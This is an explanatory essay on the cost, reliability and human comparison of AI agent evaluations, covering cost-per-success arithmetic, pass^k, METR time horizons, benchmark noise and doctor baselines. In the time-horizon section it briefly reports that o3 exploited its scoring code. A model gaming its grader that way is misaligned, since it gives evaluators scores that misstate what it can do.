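Suppose system A costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 40 percent of the time, while system B costs $5 per attempt and succeeds 80 percent of the time.

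| Cost of one check | A, per success | B, per success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free | $2.50 | $6.25 |
| $3 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| $10 | $27.50 | $18.75 |

A is the better buy if software can check the answer for free, but B is better if each check takes $10 worth of a person's time, because A needs twice as many checks.

Checking a result can cost more than producing it. PaperBench asks AI systems to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), OpenAI's o1 used about $400 of tokens per paper. Grading each replication cost $66 with a small model as the judge, and would have cost about $830 with o1.

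Failures can also do damage. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. If each failure costs *d* to put right, the cost per success rises by *d* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*. A fails 1.5 times per success and B 0.25 times. If checks are free and each failure costs $4 to put right, A costs $8.50 per success and B costs $7.25.

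The formula doesn't hold when a system can't solve some of the tasks. Suppose A always solves the same 40 tasks out of 100 and never the others. Its first pass still costs $2.50 per success, but a second pass at the other 60 costs $60 and solves nothing. The cheapest plan may then be to give B only the tasks A missed. If B can solve A's 40 tasks and 40 of the others, this plan costs $400 for 80 successes, or $5 each, compared with $6.25 for B alone. But if checking each attempt costs $10, the plan costs $25 per success, compared with $18.75 for B alone.

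### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues built their leaderboard partly because published scores for agents rarely included the cost of the runs. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks. Their software ran attempts in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines and logged every call to a model. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000 in total.

For each benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues drew a cost-accuracy frontier, which connects the systems that offer the best accuracy for a given budget. In the simplest definition, a system is on the frontier if no other system is at least as accurate for less money. Their definition is stricter and also excludes a system if a mix of two others would beat it, because a user can send each task to one or the other at random.

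On Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites, OpenAI's o4-mini at low effort solved 31.7 percent of the tasks for $162. No single system did better for less, but o4-mini is not on the cost-accuracy frontier, because a mix of two other systems would solve more tasks for about the same cost. A user who sent 95 percent of the tasks to GPT-5 and the rest to Gemini 2.0 Flash, each in its more accurate harness, would solve nearly 42 percent.

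On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier for a given benchmark. The most expensive run was on it for only one benchmark out of nine, while the very cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven. However, a very cheap system can be on the frontier even with low accuracy, because nothing else costs so little.

The paper illustrates how much harnesses matter with two systems tested on Online Mind2Web. Claude Sonnet 4 in the Browser-Use harness scored 40 percent for $1,577, while GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness scored 42 percent for $171. The first cost about nine times as much, but the two systems also use different models. Readers can compare harnesses running the same model on the leaderboard's pages *Online Mind2Web* and *SeeAct*. The last two columns give the cost per attempt and per success, calculated from the reported totals.

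| Model | Harness | Accuracy | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | SeeAct | 42.3% | $0.57 | $1.35 |
| GPT-5 | Browser-Use | 32.0% | $2.45 | $7.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SeeAct | 36.7% | $0.82 | $2.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Browser-Use | 40.0% | $5.26 | $13.14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | SeeAct | 26.7% | $0.02 | $0.06 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Browser-Use | 29.0% | $0.03 | $0.10 |

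With Claude Sonnet 4, Browser-Use cost 6.4 times as much as SeeAct and scored about 3 points higher. With GPT-5, it cost 4.3 times as much and scored 10 points lower.

Some of these costs are exactly double what they should be because the logging software counted some responses twice, according to a notice dated 5 October 2026 on the *Online Mind2Web* page. The notice doesn't list the affected models, so the true gap could be about 4.6, 9 or 18 times. The costs also leave out providers' discounts for repeated input.

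Before counting the cost of checking results, Gemini 2.0 Flash looks cheapest, at 10 cents or less per success. If a person checks each result and failures are independent, GPT-5 in SeeAct becomes cheaper once a check costs more than about $1.15, which two minutes of someone's time could easily cost. That threshold drops to about 50 cents if GPT-5's reported cost is one of the doubled ones.

### Does more reasoning effort pay?

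Kapoor and colleagues also compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. They report in their abstract that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but their count of 21 out of 36 includes runs in which accuracy stayed the same.

More effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of the 36 comparisons, or 58 percent. If effort made no difference, chance would produce this in slightly more than half of them. The result is therefore better evidence that extra effort often didn't help than that it did harm. High effort was also modest for the Claude models, which could use at most 4,096 reasoning tokens at that setting.

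Results for newer models are mixed. On Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the live version of the project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 74.5 percent on GAIA, a set of research questions. With the high-effort setting, it scored 70.9 percent at almost the same cost. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, high effort raised the model's score from 68 to 72 percent, a difference of two tasks, and lowered the cost from $506 to $464.

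The change between model generations was much larger on CORE-Bench Hard, where systems reproduce the results of research papers. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51.1 percent for $412 in a harness designed for the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8 percent for $87 in Claude Code, or 95.5 percent after people corrected grading errors. The harness changed along with the model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the model alone. Even if the double counting affected only the older run, the newer one cost less than half as much.

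Princeton has paused adding new models to its leaderboard, and the newest model among the top entries is Opus 4.5. For a more recent model, the best evidence on effort comes from ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra.

### The cost of 55 games

ARC Prize reports the total cost of each Astra run on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. The table also shows the cost per game, assuming that each total covers all 55 of these games.

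| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Per game | Provider Adapter harness | Per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | $26,098 | $475 | $17,332 | $315 |
| Extra high | $37,317 | $678 | $18,147 | $330 |
| High | $40,705 | $740 | $18,817 | $342 |
| Medium | $48,090 | $874 | $19,285 | $351 |
| Low | $38,166 | $694 | $21,298 | $387 |
| None | $49,791 | $905 | $23,457 | $426 |

Every run in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserved Astra's reasoning, scored higher and cost less than every run in the standard harness. All the standard runs were far from the cost-score frontier.

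The Provider Adapter runs also cost 26 percent less at maximum effort than at no effort, presumably because Astra wasted fewer moves when it thought for longer, and each move requires another call to the model. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, across the public and semi-private sets, the Provider Adapter runs used 49 percent fewer tokens.

All twelve totals exceed the $10,000 that ARC Prize's own rules allow for a single semi-private run. Repeated runs probably don't explain this, since ARC Prize runs each test only once. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still carries a note that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, put the cost of evaluating a leading model at tens of thousands of dollars even before Astra came out.

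The simplest explanation is that ARC Prize waived the cap for Astra, but it hasn't said so. If the totals also included the 25 public games, the high-effort Provider Adapter run would have cost $235 per game instead of $342.

ARC Prize paid its human participants $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. They attempted about nine games per session, so the fee was about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. Astra's cheapest run cost about 25 times as much per game.

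The gap is smaller per completed game, because Astra completed nearly all the games and people completed fewer. ARC Prize accepted a game only if at least two of its ten testers finished it, and for many games six or more did. With the bonus included, each game completed by a person costs about $69 if two in ten people succeed and about $26 if six in ten do. Astra's cheapest run therefore cost roughly 5 to 12 times as much per completed game. The human figures leave out what ARC Prize spent on its testing centre and staff.

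### Price, computation and energy

ARC Prize suggests the energy a participant's brain uses is a closer comparison with AI than the fee. It assumes a brain uses 20 watts, which comes to 0.03 kilowatt-hours in 90 minutes. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 0.6 cents per session, or 0.067 cents per attempted game. By this measure, Astra's cheapest run costs about 470,000 times as much as a person.

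But that ratio compares a retail price with an electricity bill. The price of Astra's tokens has to help pay for chips, buildings, staff and research as well as power. A fair energy comparison would need the electricity Astra's runs used, which ARC Prize doesn't report. The brain figure also leaves out the energy used by the rest of the body.

Retail price is the right measure for a customer, and anyone can look it up. It is a poor guide to what the provider spends, so a company could improve its position on a cost-accuracy chart by selling at a loss. Prices can also change while the model stays the same. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80 percent after its release, which would have moved o3 on every chart that uses retail price without making it more efficient.

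The amount of computation doesn't depend on anyone's pricing, so it is a better measure of how efficiently a model reaches an answer. But it leaves out the price of the hardware and how long the user has to wait. Outsiders can't directly measure the computation used by a model on a company's servers, so they usually count tokens as a rough substitute. Switching from dollars to tokens changes the results. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for only one of eight benchmarks when they measured dollars, but for three when they measured tokens.

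Energy use matters to power companies and anyone concerned about emissions, and it allows brains and chips to be compared in the same unit. An energy figure leaves out the cost of making the chips and employing the people who run them.

All three measures usually exclude the cost of training. If a company spends $1 billion training a model that handles a billion tasks, training adds $1 to the cost of each task, or $1,000 if the model handles only a million. The equivalent for people would be the cost of their upbringing and education, which ARC Prize's $12.78 figure also leaves out.

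ARC-AGI-3's own score counts moves rather than money, on the grounds that a system that needs fewer moves has learned more from each one. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, but the same run cost 25 times a human participant's fee per game.

### Why long tasks cost more

Long tasks are expensive partly because the model usually rereads the whole conversation at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second, and so on. The total is 110,000 tokens over 10 steps, but 10.1 million over 100. Willison reports a list price of $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the input costs $1.10 for 10 steps and $101 for 100 steps, or about 92 times as much for ten times as many steps.

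Longer tasks also give the system more chances to fail. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and any error makes the whole task fail, the system completes the short task 90 percent of the time and the long one 37 percent of the time. If checking the result costs nothing, the cost per success is about $1.22 for the short task and $276 for the long one.

Real systems avoid some of this. A discount on repeated input lowers the bill, although the cost still grows faster than the length. Compaction, which replaces the conversation so far with a summary, is more effective. If the harness did this every ten steps, the long task would cost about $11 plus the cost of the summaries. Errors don't always make a run fail, either. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that corrected a mistake during a run were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed as those that didn't.

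In practice, benchmark costs rise steeply with task length. Kapoor and colleagues' runs on Online Mind2Web averaged about $1.50 per task, while a 12-hour attempt to replicate one paper in PaperBench cost $400. The models and kinds of work differed, so these figures give only a rough idea of how cost grows with length.

Repeating the measurements is expensive too. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that running everything in Kapoor and colleagues' study eight times would cost about $320,000, compared with $40,000 for running it once. Independent testers who can't afford this may have to rely on single runs or on the AI companies' own figures.

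### Do falling prices make cost irrelevant?

One objection to this accounting is that cost has nothing to do with ability. For someone who wants to know whether AI can do a task at all, a success counts even if it was expensive. Prices also fall, so a result that only a rich company can afford today may be cheap next year. The fivefold drop in the reported cost of CORE-Bench Hard between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 fits this view.

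A result can be expensive because the model needed many attempts, and a price cut doesn't change how many it needs. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported two tests of o3 on 100 semi-private puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an earlier benchmark. With six samples per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7 percent for about $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 samples, it scored 87.5 percent for $4,560 a puzzle.

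The larger run cost about $5,200 per success. But it cost $453,000 more than the smaller run and solved only about 12 more puzzles, so each extra puzzle cost about $38,000. If prices fell by a factor of 100, each extra puzzle would cost only $380, but o3 would still need about 170 times as many samples as in the smaller run. The number of samples is therefore evidence about o3's ability, even if one doesn't go as far as the *ARC-AGI-3* report, which defines intelligence as efficiency. By that definition, a system that blindly tries many options is less intelligent than one that quickly works out the rules.

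Prices don't always fall for someone who wants the best model. In September 2025, GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A year later, GPT-6 Astra cost $10 and $50. Astra is much more capable, so the price of a given level of performance may well have fallen, but a customer who always buys OpenAI's flagship now pays eight times as much per input token and five times as much per output token.

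When prices fall, the cost of checking matters more. If A and B became ten times cheaper, at 10 and 50 cents per attempt, B would be the better buy whenever a check cost more than 30 cents, down from $3. With $10 checks, a success would cost $25.25 with A and $13.13 with B, and almost all of that would go to the person checking.

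## How reliably does the system succeed?

If a system always succeeded at certain tasks, nobody would need to check its work on them. An average success rate doesn't show whether there are any such tasks. Suppose two systems, Steady and Coin, both average 50 percent on a benchmark. Steady always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the others. Coin has a 50 percent chance of solving any task on each attempt.

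Pass^k is the share of tasks that a system solves in all of *k* attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *k* succeed with probability *p*^k. Coin's chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4 percent.

| System | Average | At least one success in eight (pass@8) | Eight successes in eight (pass^8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | 50% | 50% | 50% |
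| Coin | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

A user could learn which tasks Steady can do and let it do them unsupervised. Coin is better for someone who has a good way to check its work and can rerun it until an attempt passes.

From *n* recorded attempts with *c* successes, testers estimate pass^k in the same way as pass@k, but count the groups of *k* that contain only successes:

estimated pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

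If a system succeeds in eight of ten attempts, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five attempts contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22 percent. Raising the observed 80 percent success rate to the fifth power gives 33 percent, but this method overestimates pass^5 on average.

Real systems fall between Steady and Coin. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of GPT-5 in a harness called Agent S3 on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on an ordinary desktop computer. The system solved about 78 percent of the tasks at least once but only about 36 percent in all ten runs. On about 42 percent of the tasks, then, it could succeed, but a user couldn't count on it to do so.

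### Why the next run goes differently

One possible cause of inconsistent results is the randomness in how a model chooses each word. Testers can remove most of it by setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most likely next token. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did this with three open models, and also stopped each model's output from varying with the other requests the server was handling. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5 to 18.0 percent for OpenCUA and from 15.2 to 20.5 percent for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2 to 16.6 percent for a small Qwen model. For all three models, the share solved in every run was still far below the share solved in an average run.

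Runs at temperature 0 can still differ, because tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can change which token ranks highest. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a SWE-bench Verified task. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so a trivial difference near the start can change the course of a long task.

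Vague instructions are another cause. If someone asks for a "larger" chart, a system may double its size in one run and fill the page in the next, and the benchmark may accept only one of these. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state what counted as success, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45.4 to 57.6 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 61.2 to 67.3 percent, so some of the apparent unreliability evidently came from the original instructions. However, the researchers took the added details from the benchmark's scoring code, which ordinary users don't have.

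### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only one kind of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes four dimensions of reliability, based on how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear plants and cars.

| Dimension | What it covers | How Rabanser and colleagues measure it |
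| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Repeated runs go the same way | Five runs of each task, compared by outcome, actions taken and resources used |
| Robustness | Performance holds up when conditions change | Accuracy with faulty tools, altered data formats or reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | The system can tell when it has probably failed | Its stated confidence in each answer, compared with the result |
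| Safety | Failures do limited harm | Another model judges how often the system breaks rules, and how seriously |

For outcomes, they calculate the share of runs *p* in which the system solved a task, and then average this quantity over all tasks:

outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

Steady scores 1, because *p* is always 0 or 1, and Coin should score 0. But with only five runs per task, Coin would average 0.2, since five coin tosses can't split evenly.

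A system that always fails a task counts as perfectly consistent on it. If a new model goes from never solving a hard problem to solving it half the time, its consistency on that problem drops from 1 to 0, although most users would call this progress. A system with a 10 percent chance of success on every task has a consistency score of 0.64, the same as one with a 90 percent chance. Pass^k doesn't reward consistent failure, but it mixes consistency with ability, which Rabanser and colleagues wanted to keep separate.

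The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research questions, and in τ-bench the system acts as an airline's customer-service agent. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24.

Over those two years, accuracy rose substantially, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but rewording the instructions still made some perform noticeably worse. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. They also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

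The overall score behind the headline finding is an equally weighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency is an average of three parts, so whether the system gets the same outcome each time counts for only a ninth of the total. The other two parts, also a ninth each, are whether it uses a similar amount of time and money on each run and whether it takes similar actions in a similar order. The order of actions may matter to an auditor but hardly matters to a programmer who wants working code. Another two ninths measure how well the system copes with tool faults and changed formats, where most models were already near the maximum.

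Rabanser and colleagues gave safety no weight in the overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. That is a good reason, but leaving safety out also means the score misses one of the clearest improvements. They call these choices subjective and advise users to look at the measures that matter for their own work. The more useful finding is that outcomes remained inconsistent, which doesn't depend on the weights.

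Whether the finding still holds is less certain. The newest models in the study include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are both older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Consistency has to catch up as accuracy on a benchmark nears 100 percent, because a system that averages 99 percent must have a pass^8 of at least 92 percent. But newer models haven't reached that point on every benchmark. On SRE-Bench, Astra scored 88.0 percent with one attempt and 99.2 percent within four, so it must have solved at least 11 percent of the tasks on some attempts and failed them on others.

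How much reliability matters depends on whether someone checks the system's work. An assistant that succeeds 90 percent of the time and fails unpredictably can save a programmer hours if the programmer reviews its work. The same assistant would be a poor choice for issuing refunds overnight, when nobody is there to check them.

### When a wrong answer is worse than none

A system that declines questions it would probably get wrong can be more useful than a more accurate one that always guesses. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this behavior with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October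 2026).

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 4% |

Astra's hallucination rate of 59 percent covers only the questions it doesn't answer correctly, so it doesn't mean that 59 percent of its answers are wrong. To see how the rates affect a ranking, suppose that Astra answers 60 percent of the questions correctly and Argon 50 percent. These accuracies are invented, but the hallucination rates are real. Astra then gives wrong answers to 59 percent of the remaining 40 percent, or 23.6 percent of all questions, while Argon gives wrong answers to only 2 percent.

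| Marking rule | Astra | Argon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One point for a right answer, no penalty | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| One point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer | 36.4 | 48.0 |

Astra has the higher accuracy, but Argon scores higher when each wrong answer loses a point. In this example Argon overtakes Astra at a penalty of about 0.46 points, so which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Someone brainstorming quiz questions may not mind a few errors, but a pharmacist checking doses would.

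The penalty also determines when a guess is worthwhile. If a wrong answer loses *w* points, guessing gains points on average only when the chance of being right is above *w* ÷ (1 + *w*). That threshold is 50 percent for a penalty of one point and 90 percent for a penalty of nine. Most benchmarks have no penalty, so a model can only gain by guessing. A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself show that a system is reliable, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

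### How long a task can the system handle?

Reliability usually falls as tasks get longer. METR, the organisation that caught o3 exploiting its scoring code, summarises this with the time horizon. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled contractors first do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI system six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

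chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^b)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80 percent success rate. Both horizons are measured in human time, not the time the system spends working, which is typically several times shorter.

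tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's first estimates in February 2026 were 14.5 hours and 1 hour 3 minutes. METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting in early March, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, then gave the 50 percent horizon as about 12 hours.

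The 95 percent interval around that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the benchmark had few very long tasks, that many of the human completion times for those tasks were guesses, and that the model could already do most of them. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks.

METR published a further update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update added much longer tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, going from 12 hours to a 40-hour week takes about 1.7 doublings, or six months, so the new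 figure is consistent with rapid growth since Opus 4.6. But with an interval as wide as 5.3 to 66 hours, the two estimates alone can't establish the growth rate.

Anyone who needs more reliable results has to hand over much shorter tasks. METR's February estimates put Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon at about 14 hours and its 80 percent horizon at about one hour. Stricter requirements shorten the tasks much further. GPT-5's 50 and 80 percent horizons imply that *b* is about 0.81, and the curve then predicts 90 percent success on tasks of about 9 minutes and 99 percent on tasks of about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

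A time horizon doesn't show whether a system can solve the same task repeatedly. A system can average 80 percent on tasks of a given length by always solving four out of five and never the fifth, or by having an 80 percent chance on each. METR checked this for GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. According to Cotra, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

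The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Tasks that took people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that took people 30 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

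The human times are uncertain too. METR's average leaves out people who tried a task and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for them raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. But the trend is more trustworthy than any single model's horizon. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because an error that stretches all the horizons equally doesn't affect how fast they grow.

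Work inside a company is also messier than METR's self-contained tasks. In Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates of the 80 percent horizon based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Those estimates are extrapolated from other benchmark scores, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a factor of 33 is far larger than the corrections Fithian and ErnestScribbler discuss, and a manager would be unwise to read METR's hours as hours of ordinary office work.

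### An unreliable system or an unreliable score?

A system can be very unreliable and still have a precisely measured average. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, Coin would average 50 percent, and its score would typically vary by about 2.2 points from run to run. Averaging 100 runs would estimate that average to within a fraction of a point, but however many runs were made, nobody could predict whether Coin would succeed on a particular task.

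Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation by running three open models in two harnesses at two temperatures. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. DeepSWE-preview, for example, averaged 31.4 percent in one harness, but a tester who ran it only once could have reported anything from 28.8 to 32.4. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the variation.

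The standard deviation between repetitions was typically about 1.5 points. With that much variation, two equally good systems run once each will differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. A 2-point lead from single runs is therefore weak evidence that one system is better.

The number of runs that each system needs is

*n* = 2 × (2.8 × *σ* ÷ *Δ*)²

where *σ* is the standard deviation between runs and *Δ* is the lead. The 2.8 allows a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference between equal systems and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. With *σ* = 1.5 and *Δ* = 2, the answer is 8.8, so each system needs nine runs. The noisiest combination in the study, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, would need 13. For a 1-point lead, the typical figure rises to 36, because halving the lead quadruples the number of runs.

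These numbers depend on the benchmark and on how good the systems are. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks. If chance affected each task as much as it did in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation would be about 3.6 points, and detecting a 2-point lead would take about 50 runs per system. But a system that averages 95 percent on 500 tasks can't have a standard deviation above about 1 point, so four runs per system would be enough. The three models in the study averaged only 16 to 64 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

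Nine runs can establish a 2-point lead on those 500 problems, with those two harnesses. Whether the lead would survive new problems or a new harness is another matter, and Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied it on 22 benchmarks. They express the reliability of a ranking as a number between 0 and 1:

reliability = variance of real differences ÷ (variance of real differences + variance of noise)

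How well a model happens to suit its harness is part of the real difference in a ranking of complete systems, but it is noise in a ranking of models. Complete systems had reliabilities of about 0.94 to 0.99, so their rankings would barely change with new tasks of the same kind. Reliabilities for the underlying models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84.

Adding tasks can improve the reliability of model rankings only so far when a benchmark has few harnesses. Suppose models' abilities have a variance of 1, the fit between model and harness also has a variance of 1, and testers use two harnesses. With infinitely many tasks, the noise from the tasks disappears, but averaging over two harnesses only halves the variance from the fit, to 0.5. Reliability therefore can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings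 by at most about 0.10. Most benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, one of their two sources, have only two harnesses.

The ceiling on reliability can be high even with a single harness. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it would be 0.96, based on Bulut's variances of 2.40 for models and 0.10 for model-harness pairs. For a ranking meant to hold across many kinds of work, Hardy and colleagues found that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

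## What is a fair comparison with people?

Many headlines are about how AI systems compare with people, which even a very reliable ranking of the systems doesn't show. A claim such as "better than doctors" depends on two scores, the system's and the doctors', and both change with the test conditions.

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks as the AI, under stated conditions. Testers must decide who takes part, what to pay them, how much practice and time they get, what they may look up, how many attempts count, and whether they work alone. They must then choose a number to represent the group, such as the average, the median or the best score.

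### What changes the human score

*H-ARC* (2024) measured how well people solve the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and reported the results in several ways. These are the scores for the harder of its two puzzle sets.

| Attempts allowed per puzzle | Average person | Puzzles that anyone solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| 2 | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| 3 | 64.2% | 98.8% |

"Human performance" on these puzzles could therefore mean anything from 48 to 99 percent. The last column is a human version of pass@k, so comparing it with a system's single answer would be unfair.

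Some participants dropped out, so the researchers simulated their missing results. The average for three attempts is 55.9 percent under pessimistic assumptions and 68.9 percent under optimistic ones. A system that scored 62 percent might be above or below the average person, depending on how the people who left would have done.

Testers also have to define an attempt. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the next benchmark in the series, counted any puzzle that a participant viewed for more than five seconds, while *ARC-AGI-3* required more than 30 actions. Someone who looks at a task briefly and skips it lowers the human average under the first rule but is left out of the data under the second. Participants may also differ in how much practice they have had. The 407 participants in the ARC-AGI-2 tests took part in 515 sessions, so some came back with experience that a newcomer lacked.

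Pay affects how hard people try. On ARC-AGI-3, the $5 bonus for each completed game apparently led a few participants to rush, abandoning hard games to try more of the easy ones. The testers excluded these sessions, which is reasonable if the aim is to learn what people can do when they try. But excluding them raises the human score, and AI developers usually can't discard the runs in which their model stopped early.

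The word "human" can refer to different groups even within one paper. *VISTA* (2026), which presents a visual harness for AI models, uses a different kind of reference group for each of three benchmarks. For ARC-AGI-3, it uses first-time players from the general public. For a set of games called AI GameStore, it uses the median of 106 people recruited online. For Baby Vision, a test of visual puzzles, it uses the average of 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree. Each of these can be a sensible choice, but beating the human score means something different on each benchmark.

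Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations and drew up a checklist for new ones. They advise testers to state which population the participants represent, recruit enough of them, give people and AI systems the same questions, keep instructions and effort comparable, and report the uncertainty in both scores. Psychologists already know this advice because they have long had to deal with tired, confused or underpaid participants.

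### Microsoft's diagnosis study

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in the journal Science that compared their AI system, MAI-DxO, with physicians. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system simulates a panel of clinical experts, who decide what to ask the patient, which tests to order and what to make of the results. The hard cases were 304 puzzling ones from the New England Journal of Medicine. A second set consisted of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these scores:

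| Cases and conditions for the physicians | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complex cases, no references | 83% | 22% |
| Complex cases, textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

On the complex cases, the system scored 61 points higher than doctors working from memory and 47 points higher than doctors who could look things up. If the two groups were otherwise similar, access to references closed less than a quarter of the gap.

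A year earlier, Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) had not tested the effect of references. It reported a score of 19.9 percent for 21 doctors in the United States and Britain, who had agreed not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. The researchers banned search because the journal's cases are online and the doctors could have found the answers. They acknowledged that doctors at work consult textbooks and colleagues.

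The ban on looking things up disadvantages doctors more than the AI models, even though the models had no search tool either, because a model has absorbed a great deal of medical writing in training. The later study handles this much better by reporting the doctors' scores with and without the ban.

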